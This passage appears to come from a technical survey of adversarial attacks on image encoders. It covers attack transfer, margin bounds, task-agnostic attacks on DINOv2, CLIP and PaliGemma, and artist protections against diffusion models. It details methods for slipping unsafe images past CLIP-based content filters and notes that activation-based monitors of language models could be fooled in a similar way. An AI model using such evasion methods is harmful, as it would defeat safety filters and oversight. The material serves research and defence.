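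Poor transfer doesn't rule out a common cause either. In Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers, superposition caused every failure, yet attacks transferred only 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, because each network had arranged its classes differently. When strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into the same arrangement, transfer rose to 98%.

The attack also has to be a change to the input. Suppose someone rotates every code of an encoder with a matrix $Q$ and adjusts the head to undo the rotation. The new system computes the same function, so every altered image that fools the old system also fools the new one. But adding a fixed vector $v$ to the new codes is equivalent to adding $Q^\top v$ to the old ones, which is usually harmless even if $v$ was harmful in the old system. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses this argument to explain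 why attacks on inputs often transfer between models while attacks on internal representations typically do not.

The comparison by Li and colleagues separates the effect of the training method from that of the network. Attacks transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive encoder, even though both were ResNet-50s. The training method therefore seems to strongly influence which directions are harmful. Together with the collapse of nearly all the ResNets and their failure even on cleaned-up images, this favours a weak form of the shared-cause premise, which is that ordinary training of any kind leaves the code unconstrained in most directions, and the objective, the data and the network design determine which of those directions become harmful.

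### Is human vision a counterexample?

People seem to have no trouble recognising the same photographs after changes of a few brightness levels. If human vision is really stable to such changes, no property of photographs alone can make fragility inevitable. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that either small changes can fool people too, or no smooth generator with very many dimensions can describe natural images. The low dimension that Salvatore and colleagues estimate for real images is consistent with the second option. With 20 dimensions, a distance of 2 is about 45% of a typical point's distance from the origin, which is too large to count as a small change.

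The evidence that human perception is stable is weaker than everyday experience suggests. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that people made more mistakes when they briefly saw images with perturbations computed against several networks. To test whether the perturbations were simply acting as noise, the study also flipped them vertically, which keeps their statistics but means they no longer line up with the image. It concluded that the match between perturbation and image matters to human perception. People generally coped with the perturbations when they had enough time.

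*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also often misclassify attacked CIFAR-10 images. In those cases the attack may have changed what the tiny image shows, so a network that changes its answer isn't necessarily wrong. Networks would then be closer to human performance than their scores suggest. This applies mainly to the strongest networks on small images, and it can't explain why an encoder fails on a large photograph when pixel values change by one level.

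Comparisons with the brain are also hard to interpret. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) cites evidence that neurons in a visual area of the primate brain tolerate perturbations about as well as adversarially trained networks, but it also cites researchers who think such similarities depend on the experimental setup.

Researchers can't run PGD on a person because, as *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out, human perception provides no gradients and its responses vary from one viewing to the next. Every attack tried on people so far was computed on a network, and networks also look much more robust to attacks computed on other networks than to attacks computed on themselves. Human vision is therefore good evidence that an encoder can resist the perturbations that fool today's networks, but it can't show that an encoder could resist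 an attacker who knew all its connections.

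## When a displaced code changes a decision

The third premise of the general claim is that displaced codes harm the systems that use them. For a head on a frozen encoder, harm means a changed answer. Whether the answer changes depends on both the head and how far the code moves.

### The margin condition

A linear head with a yes-or-no answer changes it when its score, $s = w \cdot z + b$, crosses zero. Its margin on an image, $m = |s|$, is how far the score lies from zero. If an attack moves the code by $\Delta$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the score:

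$$|w \cdot \Delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$$

The head is therefore safe whenever

$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{m}{\|w\|}$$

Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both the margin and $\|w\|$, so it leaves this limit where it was.

The condition guarantees that the decision stays the same, but a displacement that violates it may still leave the decision unchanged. The exact change in the score is $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the displacement and the head's weights. The smallest DINOv2 produces codes of 384 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with any given $w$. A random displacement would therefore typically have to be about 20 times the safe limit to flip the decision.

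Two heads can fare differently on the same codes. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = (40x_1,\ 0.5x_2)$, a linear encoder with singular values 40 and 0.5, and let the attacker change the input by a vector of length 0.1. The code can then move by up to 4 along its first axis but only 0.05 along its second. Suppose two heads each have a margin of 1 and weights of length 1. The attacker can flip a head that reads only the first axis, because its score can change by 4, but not one that reads only the second, because its score can change by at most 0.05. Both heads still fail the margin condition, since the code can move by 4 and the safe limit is 1.

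The safe head would lose its protection with even a modest weight on the sensitive axis. With weights of $a$ on the first axis and $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ on the second, the attack succeeds once $a$ exceeds about 0.25. Real codes have hundreds of axes, and training a head only for accuracy does not penalize weight on the sensitive ones.

### A theorem that links encoder and head

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a version of the margin condition for heads with many classes. If the head gives class $j$ the score $s_j$, using weights $w_j$, and chooses class $y$, then its answer is safe from a perturbation $\delta$ if

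$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le \min_{j \neq y} \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

Each fraction is the usual margin condition for the chosen class and one rival. If "bus" scores 3 higher than "train" and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, the code has to move a distance of at least 1.5 before "train" can score higher.

A second theorem covers the head's loss, so it applies to tasks other than classification too. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over $n$ independently drawn images,

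$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; C_1 L(W)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_\varepsilon(x_i) \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here $D_\varepsilon(x_i)$ is the latent displacement of image $i$, and $L(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights. The last term accounts for sampling error. The theorem assumes that the head is linear and that the loss never exceeds $C_2$ and changes by at most $C_1$ times the change in the scores. It assumes nothing about how the encoder was trained.

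The bound is correct but very loose. Nern and colleagues took an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a head on it for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The average displacement was 0.98. For the usual classification loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $L(W)$ is the length of the longest row of weights, here 4.4, so the bound allows the loss to rise by up to about 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. A head that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure.

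The condition for single images is more useful. The next table gives results for this encoder and for one adversarially trained on ImageNet. Intel Image contains photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets.

| Encoder trained on | Head's task | Budget (levels) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
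| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 8 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 1 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The attack changed no predictions for images that met the condition. But in the first row, about two thirds of the images whose predictions stayed the same under attack did not meet it. The test also isn't a strict guarantee in practice, because Nern and colleagues estimated the displacement with PGD, which may miss the worst case.

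The hardened ImageNet encoder had an average displacement of 1.27 on ImageNet photographs, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose small images Nern and colleagues had enlarged to fit. A hardened encoder can evidently be stable on the kind of image it was trained on but unstable on other kinds. Anyone reusing one can check this on their own images before training a head, because measuring displacement requires no labels.

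Penalising large weights while training the head seemed to help. For the CIFAR-10 head in the first row, it reduced the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. But shrinking all the weights by the same factor shrinks the margins, which changes the loss without changing any answers. Some of the improvement may only mean that the head became less confident.

Another of their experiments resembles the example with two heads. They trained an encoder to recognise the orientation of simple drawn shapes, froze it, and trained separate heads to read the shapes' scale, orientation and position. All the heads used the same codes, which the attack displaced by 23.8 on average. Relative to the size of each head's weights, the attack raised the error almost three times as much for scale (3.32) as for orientation (1.20).

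These theorems show that a stable encoder protects its heads, but not whether an unstable one must harm them. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) partly answers this question for simplified data, in which each input is a mixture of a few hidden features. It proves that ordinary training can produce an encoder for which the head that does best on clean data is not robust. Answering the question for real encoders requires experiments.

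### An attack that ignores the task

Pulfer and colleagues ran the most direct test. They attacked DINOv2, which outputs one code for each patch of an image and a summary code for the whole image. Their task-agnostic attack uses 50 steps of PGD to make these codes as dissimilar as possible from the originals, without using information about any head. For comparison, they ran task-specific attacks, which optimise against a particular head's output. All attacks had the same limit, a PSNR of 40 dB. The researchers saved the altered images as ordinary files before testing them, so the changes had to survive rounding to whole brightness levels.

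| Attack | Small DINOv2: classification | Small DINOv2: segmentation | Medium DINOv2: classification | Medium DINOv2: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% | 97.0% | 80.8% |
| Summary code | 7.9% | 19.2% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| Patch codes | 0.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Summary and patch codes | 2.0% | 13.3% | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
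| Segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% | 43.9% | 8.9% |

Attacks designed without knowledge of the tasks did nearly as much damage to each task as attacks optimised against that task's own head. Even the weakest task-agnostic attack caused at least 80% of the drop caused by the task-specific attack. Differences of two or three points mean little here, because Pulfer and colleagues report 11.8% for the attack on the small model's segmentation head in their comparison with blur and compression, but 9.2% elsewhere.

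Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks transfer poorly to other tasks. Their results support this for the attack on the segmentation head, which left classification accuracy at around 40%, but not for the attack on the classification head, which reduced segmentation about as much as the attack on the summary code did. In their examples, the classification attack often left the outlines of objects almost intact and changed only the label, for instance from "bus" to "train". The segmentation score counts a wrong label as an error even when the outline is perfect.

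The direction of the displacement mattered as well as its size. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the summary code at each of the small encoder's 12 layers and measured how similar the final summary code was to the original. Attacks on layers 1 and 7 both left a cosine similarity of 0.5, yet classification accuracy was 64.5% after one attack and 82.4% after the other. Attacking the last layer lowered the similarity to −0.8 and left accuracy at 7.5%, slightly higher than the 6.2% after an attack on layer 11, where the similarity was near zero. If the head also took the patch codes as input, those codes may explain part of these differences.

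Some heads are less exposed than these two. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found in *Backbone is All You Need* that, for one specialised yes-or-no task, moving the code changed far fewer decisions than attacking the known head did.

### Search, captions and questions

Pulfer and colleagues used the same method on other systems, again with a PSNR of 40 dB. They tested image search on photographs of Oxford buildings, and CLIP on classifying ImageNet-style photographs from the names of the classes. They also tested PaliGemma, which joins the SigLIP image encoder to a language model that writes captions and answers questions.

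| System | Task | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | search, easy queries | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2, largest | search, easy queries | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| DINOv2, largest | search, hard queries | 52.3 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | classification | 55.95% | 0.03% |
| CLIP | correct class among top five | 83.39% | 0.21% |
| PaliGemma | captions (CIDEr score) | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| PaliGemma | yes-or-no questions | 95.9% | 76.0% |
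| PaliGemma | questions about numbers | 72.5% | 38.7% |
| PaliGemma | other questions | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The margin condition applies to CLIP's classifier because it is linear, and that classifier failed almost completely. The condition doesn't apply in this form to the search system, which compares codes without a trained head.

PaliGemma is a harder test because its language model is a large nonlinear network, which the theorems of Nern and colleagues don't cover. The attack needed less computation because it never ran the language model. PaliGemma described a clean photograph as two black swans swimming in a pond, but for the attacked version it mentioned only some objects on a surface with a wall behind them. It described an attacked picture of three dogs near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse.

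Question-answering scores fell less than the others, partly because a model can often answer without seeing the image properly. Guessing gets about half of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions right, so a drop from 95.9% to 76.0% is a larger loss of useful ability than it seems. The damage also depended strongly on the size of the change. The CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 33.0 at 45 dB and 3.6 at 35 dB.

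### Resizing, compression and blur

Resizing or flipping an image can undo Pulfer and colleagues' attack, and JPEG compression does little harm to clean photographs, so a system could compress every image as a defence that takes little computation. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other treatments on the small DINOv2 with an attack budget of 3 brightness levels (a PSNR of roughly 40 dB).

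The attacks were ordinary PGD and a stronger method called SIA. At each step, SIA makes several copies of the image, randomly resizes, flips, rotates or adds noise to blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. The resulting perturbation is more likely to remain effective after a system processes the image. In the table, the classification attacks target the head, while the search attacks use only the encoder.

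| Treatment before encoding | Classification: clean | PGD | SIA | Search: clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flip from left to right | 94.8% | 31.5% | 1.2% | 85.5 | 82.0 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | 84.6 | 82.7 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 82.1 | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.1 | 75.7 | 71.7 |

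Flipping or compressing the image almost completely restored search under PGD but did little against SIA. The fragility of Pulfer and colleagues' attack is therefore better evidence about plain PGD than about the encoder.

Blur held up much better. So did dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the dithering and used a straight-through estimator to get past the rounding. This lowered accuracy only from 79.6% to 77.3%. But the attack, as they describe it, imitates the dithering but not the blur that follows. An attacker could easily include the blur, which has a simple gradient, so 77.3% is probably too high.

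### One perturbation for every image

An attacker can add one fixed perturbation to every image, as in Çağatan and colleagues' tests. Once the attacker has computed it, adding it to another image takes almost no further computation. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) looked for a perturbation of this kind that would also work with heads the attacker had never seen.

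Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to produce the perturbation. They trained it to push the codes of altered images away from those of the originals and to change the images' fine texture, while keeping the perturbation small. The attacker needs the encoder and some unlabelled images, which need not resemble the ones the victim's system will handle. The researchers tested 14 methods of training encoders, all with the same network design (ResNet-18, also small), and trained heads for four datasets, including one of traffic signs.

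With a budget of 10 levels, the attack's average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 83% for encoders trained on ImageNet. Individual results varied more widely, from 30% for one perturbation against a SimCLR encoder to over 97% for others. Zhou and colleagues define success as a change in the head's prediction, which may inflate the rates for tasks with many classes and weak heads, whose predictions were already unstable.

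A visible patch covering 3% of the image, placed in the bottom right corner, had an average success rate between 78% and 94% for the CIFAR-10 encoders and above 91% for all the ImageNet encoders. The patch replaces some pixels completely, so it isn't a small change in the usual sense. But the head should still recognise the object in the other 97% of the picture, and an attacker could print a patch and stick it on a real object.

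### Choosing the head's answer in advance

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can get it through latent matching, even without knowing the head. If an altered image has exactly the same code as a target image, every head gives both the same answer. The margin condition here helps the attacker, because an inexact match also guarantees the target's answer if the altered code is within $m/\|w\|$ of the target's code, where $m$ is the head's margin on the target.

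In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a network to produce a different perturbation for each image, meant to move its code toward that of one chosen picture. When they trained the network on CIFAR-10 images and attacked heads for STL10, another set of ten everyday classes, the heads gave the chosen answer 93% of the time on average. For heads that recognise animals, success averaged 61% and ranged from 21% to 98% across encoders. Against CLIP, success ranged from 68% to 100%, depending on the images used.

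These rates are hard to compare with the others because Lei and colleagues do not report the largest pixel change they allowed. The attack also worked well only with a separate perturbation for each image. With a single perturbation for all images, average success on the animal pictures fell from nearly 100% to 9%. It is evidently much easier to displace every code than to move them all to the same chosen place.

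### When the victim's encoder is different

All these attackers had a copy of the encoder they were attacking. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked each of 18 encoders with perturbations computed on the others. At 40 dB the perturbations transferred poorly and without a clear pattern, though somewhat better between different sizes of the same model.

Attacks transferred better between encoders when the changes were larger and the attack method was stronger. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on iBOT, a relative of DINO, at 32 dB, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels. DINOv2 still classified 85.5% of images correctly under plain PGD, compared with about 90% without an attack, but only 39.2% under SIA. Using a different encoder from the attacker's therefore gives some protection, but less than the results at 40 dB suggest.

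Many companies start from a public encoder and adjust it. Full fine-tuning retrains all its weights for the new task. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them, which takes far fewer resources. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Pulfer and colleagues computed task-agnostic attacks on three public encoders and tested them on fine-tuned copies. One of the encoders, MSN, learns by matching the codes of masked and unmasked views.

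| Encoder | Accuracy under attack: frozen | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Low-rank fine-tuning offered almost no protection, presumably because it changes the encoder so little, whereas full fine-tuning made the attack nearly harmless. The fully fine-tuned encoders may still be vulnerable to an attacker who obtains their weights and runs PGD on them directly, which Pulfer and colleagues didn't test.

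Other studies found that attacks survived full fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues report that their universal perturbations still worked well against fully fine-tuned MoCo encoders. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL10, and their attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in 16 of 18 cases. They suggest that fine-tuning had barely changed the encoder's weights. That would explain why their results differ from those of Pulfer and colleagues, who fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is far larger and probably changed the weights more. If so, fine-tuning protects a system only to the extent that it substantially changes the encoder, and the system's owner can't assume that it has done so.

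The broadest evidence comes from *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 352 classifiers built from 21 families of public encoders, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. An attack that used only the public encoder's weights did more damage than a strong attack that repeatedly queried the finished classifier, and it came close to an attack with full knowledge of the classifier. It was also generally more effective than attacks computed on a substitute classifier built with partial knowledge of the target's training.

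### Why a shared encoder is a common point of failure

Suppose fifty products use the same public encoder, each with its own secret head. An attacker can download the encoder, alter an image until its code is badly wrong and submit that image to all fifty. If each product had its own separately trained encoder, the attacker would have to gain access to each one or rely on attacks made on a different encoder, which work less well. Belousov and colleagues therefore call shared frozen encoders "a single point of failure", and Silva and colleagues argue that widespread reuse makes attacks on these models more dangerous.

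Sharing an encoder also makes adding a second classifier less useful. Suppose a website checks every upload with two classifiers, and each misses 10% of altered images. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of altered images get past both. If both receive the same displaced codes, they may miss the same images, and up to 10% get through. Buying the classifiers from different companies doesn't help if both use the same encoder.

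The owner of a head can do little about this alone. Retraining the head doesn't make the codes more stable, and avoiding the sensitive directions may mean giving up information that the task needs. The encoder's publisher could release a more robust version, but every customer would then have to train a new head, because the old heads would not work with the new codes.

The attacker still has to know or guess which encoder a product uses, and to submit images whose alterations survive the product's own processing. Guessing may not be hard, since a few public encoders are very popular and an attacker can optimise a perturbation against several at once, as Shahgir and colleagues did. Full fine-tuning on plenty of data can stop the same perturbation from working across products, but each product then needs its own copy of the encoder, so one pass through a shared network can no longer serve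 them all.

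## Systems that use distances between codes or decode them

An image search engine compares codes directly, and an image generator may decode them. Neither has a trained head whose margin could keep the output unchanged when a code shifts slightly, so the harm depends on the assumptions its designers made about the codes.

### Distance as a measure of similarity

Image search assumes that pictures with nearby codes look alike. Suppose the nearest stored code is at distance $d_1$ from the query's code and the next nearest is at $d_2$. Moving the query's code by $\Delta$ lengthens the first distance by at most $\|\Delta\|$ and shortens the second by at most the same amount, so the top result is safe if

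$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}$$

Few encoders learn to keep this gap wide, and it tends to narrow as a collection grows. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, for example, task-agnostic attacks reduced DINOv2's search scores almost to zero.

LPIPS, a learned perceptual metric, compares two images by the distance between their activations in a trained network, because pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that changing pixels by at most 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) gave nearly every test photograph an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from its original, a distance at which people can normally see a difference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reversed which of two distorted images a perceptual metric rated closer to the original, while people's opinion stayed the same.

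DreamSim, a newer metric, joins the codes of DINO and two versions of CLIP and adjusts them to match human judgements. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested DreamSim and several alternatives on two tasks. In the first, the metric has to pick which of two pictures people find more like a third, so guessing scores 50%. The attack changes the third picture by up to 4 levels.

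The second task is to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection of 1,500. The attacker changes an image by up to 8 levels to move its code towards the codes of 16 harmless pictures. None of the 16 is in the collection, so the attacker needs the encoder but not the collection.

| Metric | Agreement with people: clean | Attacked | Unsafe images caught: clean | Attacked |
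|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| CLIP with adversarial training | 90.6% | 74.3% | 92.2% | 75.0% |

The person who uploads an image controls the input to such a filter and may have a strong motive to evade it. The attack can also make the filter flag harmless pictures. With CLIP's codes, the filter labelled 4.0% of harmless pictures as unsafe before the attack and 89.2% after it.

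A trained classifier head gave limited protection. The organisation LAION filters its image collections with a small classifier on top of CLIP's codes. It caught 99.6% of unsafe images normally and 28.2% when the encoder was attacked. In the same two-class test, the nearest-neighbour filter with ordinary CLIP codes fell from 99.4% to 4.2%, though it used a different CLIP encoder. An attacker who also knew LAION's classifier could get every unsafe image past it.

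*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) warns that attackers could also get past filters that use perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognising copies of known images.

### A metric with a guarantee

LipSim, the fourth metric in the table, limits how far a small change can move any distance. Its encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and produces codes of length 1, and its distance is $d(x,y) = 1 - f(x)\cdot f(y)$. For any change $\delta$ to the first image,

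$$|d(x+\delta,y) - d(x,y)| = |(f(x+\delta)-f(x))\cdot f(y)| \le \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le \|\delta\|$$

This is not enough on its own, because an encoder with nearly constant codes would satisfy it too. A useful guarantee has to compare the change with the gap between the alternatives. If $x$ is closer to $x_0$ than to $x_1$, the metric's choice between them is safe from any change of Euclidean length less than

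$$\frac{d(x,x_1)-d(x,x_0)}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|}$$

This has the same form as Nern and colleagues' condition for a linear head, except that the codes of the two candidates replace the class weights.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of clean examples, well below DreamSim's 96.2%. It provably kept the right answer on 66.4% of examples for changes of length 36/255, and on 23.5% for changes of length 108/255. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the larger change has a root-mean-square size of about 0.3 brightness levels. In tests, LipSim was also fairly robust to changes larger than these. Another version scored 72.2% under an attack of length 2, or about 1.3 levels, while DreamSim scored 0.9%.

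### Distance as a sign of abnormality

Engineers can use an autoencoder to look for faults or fraud without examples of either. They train it only on normal inputs and treat a large reconstruction error, $\|x - g(f(x))\|$, as a warning. This assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly.

In such a system, a fragile encoder mainly causes false alarms. In the earlier two-pixel example, changing one pixel by 0.01 moved the code by 10, so it would also raise the reconstruction error from 0 to about 10. The attacks by Kuzina and colleagues and by Ramanaik and colleagues would also set off alarms, because they ruined the reconstructions of slightly altered images.

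Hiding a real fault is harder, because the attacker has to make the autoencoder reproduce the fault. Moving a cracked part's code to that of an intact part doesn't hide the crack, because the decoder then outputs an intact part, which still differs from the input.

Other detectors use no decoder and instead measure how far an input's code is from the codes of normal inputs. Latent matching directly threatens these detectors because it can produce codes that look normal, as Sabour and colleagues found. Monitors that flag unusual internal activations in a language model rely on a similar assumption, that abnormal inputs produce abnormal activations.

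These attacks were on autoencoders and classifiers, not on working anomaly detectors, so they show that failures are possible but not how common they are. The risk also depends on who controls the input. It is higher in card fraud detection, where the fraudster chooses many details of a transaction, than in monitoring bearings for wear, where nobody is normally manipulating the sensor readings.

### The code as a substitute for the input

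Learned compression uses an encoder and decoder in place of a format such as JPEG. The sender rounds the code and stores it in as few bits as possible, and the receiver decodes it, assuming that the result resembles the original. That assumption fails for Kos and colleagues' altered kitten picture. Whoever supplies a picture controls the encoder's input, so they can alter the picture before it is encoded.

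A displaced code may also take up more space. A compressor typically uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a code to which it assigns probability $p$, so if an attack makes the code 1,000 times less probable, the file grows by about 10 bits.

Someone who can intercept the message may instead change the code. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes altered codes from altered inputs, and the two need different defences. A digital signature can reveal that someone changed the code on its way to the receiver, but it can't reveal an altered input, because the receiver then gets the code exactly as the sender's encoder produced it.

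Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, ran PGD on the codes of small VAEs trained on digits, clothing and faces. The attacker could read and change a code and see the decoder's output. At an attack strength of 1.0, a VAE trained on digits produced almost entirely black images. That strength allows a large change to the code, since the prior has a standard deviation of only 1 in each dimension, and a good decoder should produce a different image for a distant code. They also report substantial damage at half that strength.

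Autoencoders that output a single code instead of a distribution over codes were slightly more robust than matching VAEs. Their robustness scores were 11% to 14% higher on digits, but at most about 1% higher on faces.

Lu and Chen also found that increasing β made a TC-VAE less robust to attacks on the code, although earlier studies had found that it improved robustness to attacks on the input. A change in the scale of the codes could explain both results, since shrinking all the codes makes the encoder look more stable and the decoder look more sensitive.

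### The encoder inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators use latent diffusion. A VAE's encoder turns each training image into a code, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to remove noise from these codes. To generate an image, the system starts with a random code, removes noise in many steps guided by a text description, and decodes the result.

Editing a photograph uses the encoder, and so does personalisation, in which someone fine-tunes the generator on a few pictures so that it can imitate a person or an artist's style. Both rely on the code to describe the picture accurately. Creating a picture from text alone doesn't use the encoder.

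Artists can exploit the encoder's fragility to protect their work. Before posting a picture, the artist adds a small perturbation designed to give a generator the wrong idea of it. Glaze and PhotoGuard move the picture's code towards that of a different image, which is latent matching. AdvDM instead tries to increase the denoiser's error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

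where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the code at step $t$, $z_t$ is the noisy code and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Mist combines the two approaches.

Even the attacks aimed at the denoiser seem to work mainly through the encoder. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist could all change a picture's code about ten times as much as its pixels, measured on a common scale. Encoding and decoding a protected picture, without the denoiser, produced much the same distortions as editing it. When they changed the code directly, with a limit nearly ten times the usual one for pixels, the denoiser still made reasonable estimates. They also left the denoiser's gradient out of the attack, which halved the computation without weakening the protection.

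Later work supports this. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue, 2024) reports that nearly all attacks designed for latent diffusion models fail on pixel-space diffusion models, which have no encoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that attacks were much less effective when they couldn't use the encoder's gradients.

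*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) disagrees and names the denoising process as the most vulnerable part. But a change to the image reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, so a large error in the denoiser's output doesn't show which of the two caused it. The experiments that bypass or remove the encoder are better evidence of which part is vulnerable.

### How well image protection holds up

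The artist has to perturb the picture before releasing it and cannot change the perturbation once someone has downloaded a copy. That person can then choose how to process the picture and which generator to use. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, consider this disadvantage inherent. They found that readily available processing, such as upscaling, could defeat Glaze, Mist and a third tool, Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze did much worse even when a forger only switched to a different fine-tuning script. In response, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study.

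In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks. They computed the perturbations against one version of Stable Diffusion, with a budget of 16 levels. The table shows how closely edits of the protected pictures matched edits of the originals, measured as PSNR in decibels, so a higher figure means weaker protection. For comparison, edits of unprotected pictures scored 22.2 after JPEG compression.

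| Protection | No processing | JPEG compression | Retuned encoder | Picture rebuilt by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 |

All three treatments weakened the other three protections as well. The retuned encoder is the most relevant here because it shows how closely a perturbation depends on the encoder the artist computed it for. The new encoder only has to withstand an attack designed for its predecessor. Making Stable Diffusion's encoder more robust, as *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* does, would therefore tend to weaken the artist's protection.

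Perturbations also leave recognisable traces. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns from public examples to detect and remove perturbations. The University of Cambridge reports that the system detected pictures protected with Nightshade, another tool for artists, with 99.98% accuracy.

Some pictures are much harder to protect than others, which average results don't show. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six protection methods to 300 artworks and found that works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. They counted a work as protected if roughly half the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. After one of Hönig and colleagues' clean-up methods was applied, the best single choice of protection met this standard for only 47% to 55% of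 works, depending on the measure, even with a budget of 18 levels. The standard is lenient, since a forger can generate several imitations and keep the good ones.

Kang and colleagues' own tool, PATINA, predicts which works will remain exposed, so the artist can decide whether to post them. After the clean-up, 33% of the works it flagged met the standard on one measure of style, compared with 74% of the rest.

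Newer editors can place a person from a single photograph into a new scene without personalisation. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested protections on two of them. On FLUX.2, pushing the photograph's code away from its original value with a budget of 8 levels reduced the share of successful edits from 83% to 5%. On FIBO-Edit, a budget of 32 levels reduced it only from 49% to 25%. Fragile encoders are therefore still useful to the owner of a picture, but how useful depends on the system.

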